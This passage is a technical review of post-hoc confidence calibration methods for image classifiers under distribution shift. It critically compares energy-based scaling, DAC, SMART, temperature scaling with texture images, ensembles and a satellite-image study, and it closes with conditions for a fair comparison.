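Kim and Kwon write that their method, energy-based scaling, "alone achieved the best performance". Roschewitz and colleagues later summarised the same paper as finding the best results when the method was combined with DAC. Neither statement fits the whole table. Energy-based scaling was best alone on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, and best with DAC on CIFAR-100-C. Its average over the three sets is 7.62% alone and 7.51% with DAC, a difference too small to favour either version with only one network per test set.

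Another reason to distrust this comparison is that SPL without DAC does much worse here than in Kim and Kwon's main experiment. For a VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, its mean ECE is 27.97% here and 8.23% there. The main experiment also includes clean images, but these make up at most a sixth of the average, so excluding them could raise the 8.23% to no more than 9.9%. ETS shows a similar mismatch, with 11.99% in one table and 22.21% in the other. The 8.23% is lower than every CIFAR-100-C result in the DAC comparison, so DAC's large gains in that comparison may partly reflect badly fitted baselines.

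### Setting the temperature from the top two logits

*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature* (SMART; Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) sets the temperature from an even simpler signal, the margin m between the two highest logits. A neural network with 16 hidden units and 49 parameters converts the margin into a temperature. It is trained to minimise a smoothed version of ECE, in which each prediction counts partly towards several neighbouring bins.

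Their argument for the margin is that it limits which temperatures can produce a given confidence p. With K classes and p above 0.5,

$$\frac{m}{\log\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p}}\;\le\;T\;\le\;\frac{m}{\log\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

For a margin of 2 and a target confidence of 0.8, the temperature must be 1.44 with two classes. With 1,000 classes it can be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.44, depending on the other 998 logits, so the bound is not very tight. The range widens in proportion to the margin under Guo and colleagues' own formula, although they state that it narrows. The bound also doesn't determine what the confidence should be, which is the harder problem under shift.

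SMART and energy-based scaling use different information from the logits. SMART gives the logit pairs (10, 8) and (3, 1) the same temperature because both have a margin of 2, while energy-based scaling treats them very differently.

SMART had the lowest ECE in every test on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Sketch. The table gives some of these results in percent, with ImageNet-C at severity 5. ProCal is the method that uses distances at the penultimate layer, and PTS sets each temperature from the ten highest class scores.

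| Test set and network | No correction | Temperature scaling | PTS | SPL | ProCal | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 13.82 | 1.97 | 1.12 | 5.61 | 5.79 | 0.62 |
| ImageNet-C, ViT-B/16 | 8.28 | 5.24 | 1.27 | 1.71 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Sketch, ResNet-50 | 22.32 | 2.06 | 1.69 | 9.76 | 9.52 | 0.92 |
| Sketch, DenseNet-121 | 20.13 | 1.67 | 1.93 | 9.20 | 12.93 | 0.59 |
| Sketch, ViT-B/16 | 16.57 | 5.75 | 1.33 | 5.70 | 5.67 | 0.98 |

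These errors look too low for corrections fitted on clean photographs. The DenseNet-121 had an ECE of only 2.53% on clean ImageNet photographs before correction, so a temperature fitted on them would change its confidence by a few percentage points and could hardly remove most of a 20-point error on sketches. In Kim and Kwon's tests, temperature scaling lowered a DenseNet-201's ECE on the same sketches only from 28.07% to 25.62%.

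The most likely explanation is that Guo and colleagues fitted the corrections on labelled sketches and labelled damaged images. They state that they used 20% of the official validation set for fitting, but not whether those images were ordinary photographs or shifted ones. If they were shifted, the results show that SMART adapts well once labels from the new domain are available, which is useful but easier than correcting a network before the shift occurs. SPL and ProCal still had high errors on sketches, so they may have been fitted on different data from the other methods.

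The training objective accounts for part of SMART's advantage. On clean ImageNet images with a ViT-B/16, SMART had an ECE of 3.62% when trained to minimise the NLL and 0.48% when trained to minimise the smoothed ECE. Changing the objective in the same way lowered the ECE of PTS from 5.69% to 0.77%. A low ECE alone is weak evidence, and Guo and colleagues report no NLL or Brier score for the shifted sets. They also did not compare SMART with DAC or energy-based scaling, so it is unclear whether using hidden layers would improve SMART.

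### 420 networks and eight tasks

Roschewitz and colleagues ran the broadest test on real-world shifts. For each of eight tasks, they trained six types of network from random weights and fine-tuned four or five large pretrained networks. They repeated this with five training objectives, producing 420 networks in total.

The mammogram networks, for example, were trained on 2D images from one scanner model. Their test sets contained images from five other scanner models and a different type of image from the original scanner model. The tissue classifiers were trained on samples from three hospitals and tested on samples from two others.

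Roschewitz and colleagues compared ten post-hoc methods. Most are versions of four corrections: temperature scaling, IRM, energy-based scaling and IROVaTS, which combines ETS with a separate rising curve for each class. They fitted these corrections both with and without unrelated images, to separate the effect of the energy formula from that of the extra data. They also added DAC to several of them.

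The unrelated images were always textures, and there were about a tenth as many of them as validation images. For temperature scaling, IRM and IROVaTS, each texture had a target probability of 1/K for every class. Of the four methods, only IROVaTS could change predictions, and it tended to lower accuracy.

For networks trained from scratch, the corrections fitted with textures had the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, by both ECE and the Brier score. The difference between fitting with and without textures was statistically significant, but the differences among the corrections fitted with textures were not. Temperature scaling with textures gave the most consistent results and did at least as well as energy-based scaling, a more elaborate method, when both had the same data. This agrees with Kim and Kwon's ImageNet results, where energy-based scaling without unrelated images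 was no better than temperature scaling.

The result also held for the fine-tuned networks, where temperature scaling with textures had the best average of in-domain and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks. The fine-tuned networks were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, even when the latter used energy-based scaling. A vision transformer of the same size did worse when trained from scratch, so the advantage came from pretraining rather than size.

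### What DAC added on real-world shifts

DAC's effect depended heavily on the task. Roschewitz and colleagues present these results as charts and describe the effect on five tasks.

| Task | What changes | Effect of adding DAC on ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms (EMBED) | Scanner | Substantial improvement |
| Tissue samples (CameLyon) | Hospital and staining | Worse under shift with IROVaTS and energy-based scaling |
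| Chest X-rays (CXR) | Scanner, patients, share of diseased cases | Little change |
| Living17 and Entity30 | Subtypes within each category | Little change |

These results are much less favourable than DAC's original ones on corrupted images. The type of shift alone doesn't explain the difference, because a new scanner and a new stain both change how an image looks, yet DAC helped with one and hurt with the other.

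A new stain might be a harmless change that makes DAC lower confidence too far, but this is a guess, because ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The small change on the object collections is easier to explain. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar dog breed may have features close to those of familiar breeds, even when the network misclassifies it.

The mixed results show that DAC's weights, which come from in-domain data, can't be relied on to help on a new task. Hidden layers may still be useful under real-world shift.

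### Better calibration under shift can cost accuracy of confidence in-domain

Texture images can help even if they contain no information about the shift. In the earlier example, ten validation pictures had the logits 3, 1 and 0, and a temperature of 1.57 gave them the correct confidence of 0.70. If engineers add one texture picture with the same logits and a target of one third for each class, the best temperature rises to 1.75 and the confidence falls to 0.67.

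| Images | Accuracy | Confidence, fitted without texture | Confidence, fitted with texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Shifted | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The temperature reduces the error on shifted images from 10 to 7 percentage points but creates an error of 3 points on in-domain images. A single temperature cannot avoid this trade-off because it applies equally to both groups.

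Roschewitz and colleagues saw this pattern on five of the eight tasks: Living17, Entity30, RETINA, CameLyon and CXR. It was strongest for corrections that used textures. They found that setting the number of textures to a tenth of the validation set's size was a reasonable compromise for most corrections and tasks. The best number differed between tasks, and choosing it precisely would require labelled shifted data.

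The main argument for DAC and energy-based scaling is that setting a temperature for each input could avoid the trade-off by lowering confidence only on shifted images. But on these tasks, energy-based temperatures had no significant advantage over a single temperature fitted with textures, apparently because free energy was not a good enough indicator of which inputs needed lower confidence.

Changes to training can have a similar effect. Label smoothing replaces the usual target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower one and gives the rest to the other classes. Entropy regularisation rewards the network for spreading its probability more evenly. Among uncorrected networks trained from scratch, combining the two gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and half the ECE of ordinary training on Living17 and Entity30. After a post-hoc correction, however, the training objective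 made no consistent difference, so there is no need to retrain a network for this reason if it can be corrected afterwards.

### Combining several networks

Averaging the predictions of three networks improved calibration both in-domain and under shift with every correction Roschewitz and colleagues used. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging gave a lower ECE under shift, while applying it to the average gave a lower ECE in-domain on five tasks.

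This is probably because averaging lowers confidence when networks disagree. Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and another gives "cat" 0.3 and "dog" 0.7. Their confidences average 0.8, but the averaged prediction is "cat" with a confidence of only 0.6. Fitting a temperature after averaging adjusts this lower confidence to match the accuracy on clean images, while fitting the temperatures beforehand preserves the reduction, which helps when accuracy falls.

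This would also explain why textures often made the combined networks worse, even though they had improved single networks. Averaging already lowers the confidence, so raising the temperatures as well may lower it too far. The best overall results came from fine-tuned networks, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each before averaging. This is a strong alternative to DAC for anyone who has the compute to run three networks, and it needs neither hidden features nor unrelated images.

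### Satellite images

*Beyond Accuracy*, the August 2026 study of satellite and aerial images, looked at hidden features and calibration together. It tested 16 fixed networks, each with a linear classifier on top, on four classification datasets under three kinds of simulated damage: cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Eight of the networks were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one had random features.

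On clean images, the two pretrained groups were nearly equal, with average ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. On damaged images, the satellite networks became more overconfident, and their features changed less. The study measured this change with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of images is arranged in feature space before and after the damage. A value of 1 means the arrangement is the same. At the last layer, CKA averaged 0.82 for the satellite networks and 0.61 for the others, yet the satellite networks lost just as much of the information needed for the task.

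The satellite networks also made more errors that a distance measure might catch. About 14% of their test images had a wrong prediction, a confidence above 0.9 and features that had moved more than the median, compared with 6% for the networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. However, the study measured this movement by comparing each damaged image with its clean version, which is not available once a network is deployed. CKA cannot replace that comparison because it ignores any movement that all images share. If cloud moved every feature vector by the same amount in the same direction, CKA would stay at 1, while distances to the training data could rise a lot.

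None of the three remedies in the study solved the problem. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, did not prevent the loss of calibration, nor did averaging five linear classifiers. These classifiers used the same features, so they probably disagreed less than the separate networks in Roschewitz and colleagues' ensembles. A Gaussian process on the last features roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, a stronger form of the same trade-off. The study did not test neighbour distances or probes at several layers, so it does not show whether these signals would improve calibration on satellite images.

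### Why corruption benchmarks and real-world shifts can disagree

Heavy corruption removes information from an image, so accuracy almost always falls and lowering confidence usually helps. At severity 5, the ResNet-50 in the SMART tests classified only 19% of ImageNet-C images correctly. A correction that only lowers confidence on strange-looking images will do well on average across such test sets. Changes of scanner or location can be milder, and some alter how an image looks without making it harder to classify.

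Unlike simulated damage, real-world shifts can also change how common each class is, which need not affect the features. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are ill, and 80% of the X-rays with a certain appearance come from ill patients. At another hospital, only 10% of patients are ill. If each group's X-rays look the same as at the first hospital, only 31% of those with this appearance come from ill patients. A confidence of 0.80 is then far too high, but these X-rays are the same distance from the training data as before. DAC cannot detect this change, and neither can a correction that uses the logits of one image at a time. Four of Roschewitz and colleagues' tasks involve such a change.

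The best-calibrated network can depend on the kind of image damage. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated under moderate cloud but only average under motion blur. The networks' ranking by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under moderate cloud (rank correlation 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

Corruption benchmarks can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ninety corrupted versions of one test set contain the same objects and are often variations on a few effects, such as blur, so improvements on all ninety are not independent. Real-world tasks, on the other hand, each provide only a few shifts. The chest X-ray task has just one shifted test set, so its result may be specific to the two X-ray collections used.

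### Conditions for a fair comparison

To find out whether hidden layers improve on the best logit-only methods, an experiment would have to keep several things equal:

- **Extra data.** If one method uses unrelated images, the others should get them too. DAC also uses the training set a second time, so a logit-only method should be allowed to use the logits of the same training examples.
- **Fitting data.** All methods should use the same labelled images from the same domain. Labels from the shifted domain answer a different question and belong in a separate test.
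- **Objective.** Since minimising a smoothed ECE improved both SMART and PTS, a difference in objectives can easily look like a difference in signals.
- **Layers.** The same distance formula should be tried on the logits, on one late layer and on several layers. Otherwise it is unclear whether a gain comes from using distances or from using more layers.
- **Tuning.** Each method should get a similar number of attempts at choosing layers, neighbours or unrelated images, without access to the final test sets.
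- **In-domain cost.** One can raise the single temperature until its in-domain ECE matches that of DAC, then compare the two under shift. If DAC is no better at that point, its gain came from lower confidence in general rather than from recognising shifted inputs.

Roschewitz and colleagues come closest to these conditions. They gave the main corrections the same unrelated images, measured both sides of the trade-off, and used the Brier score as well as ECE. However, DAC was the only hidden-layer method they tested.
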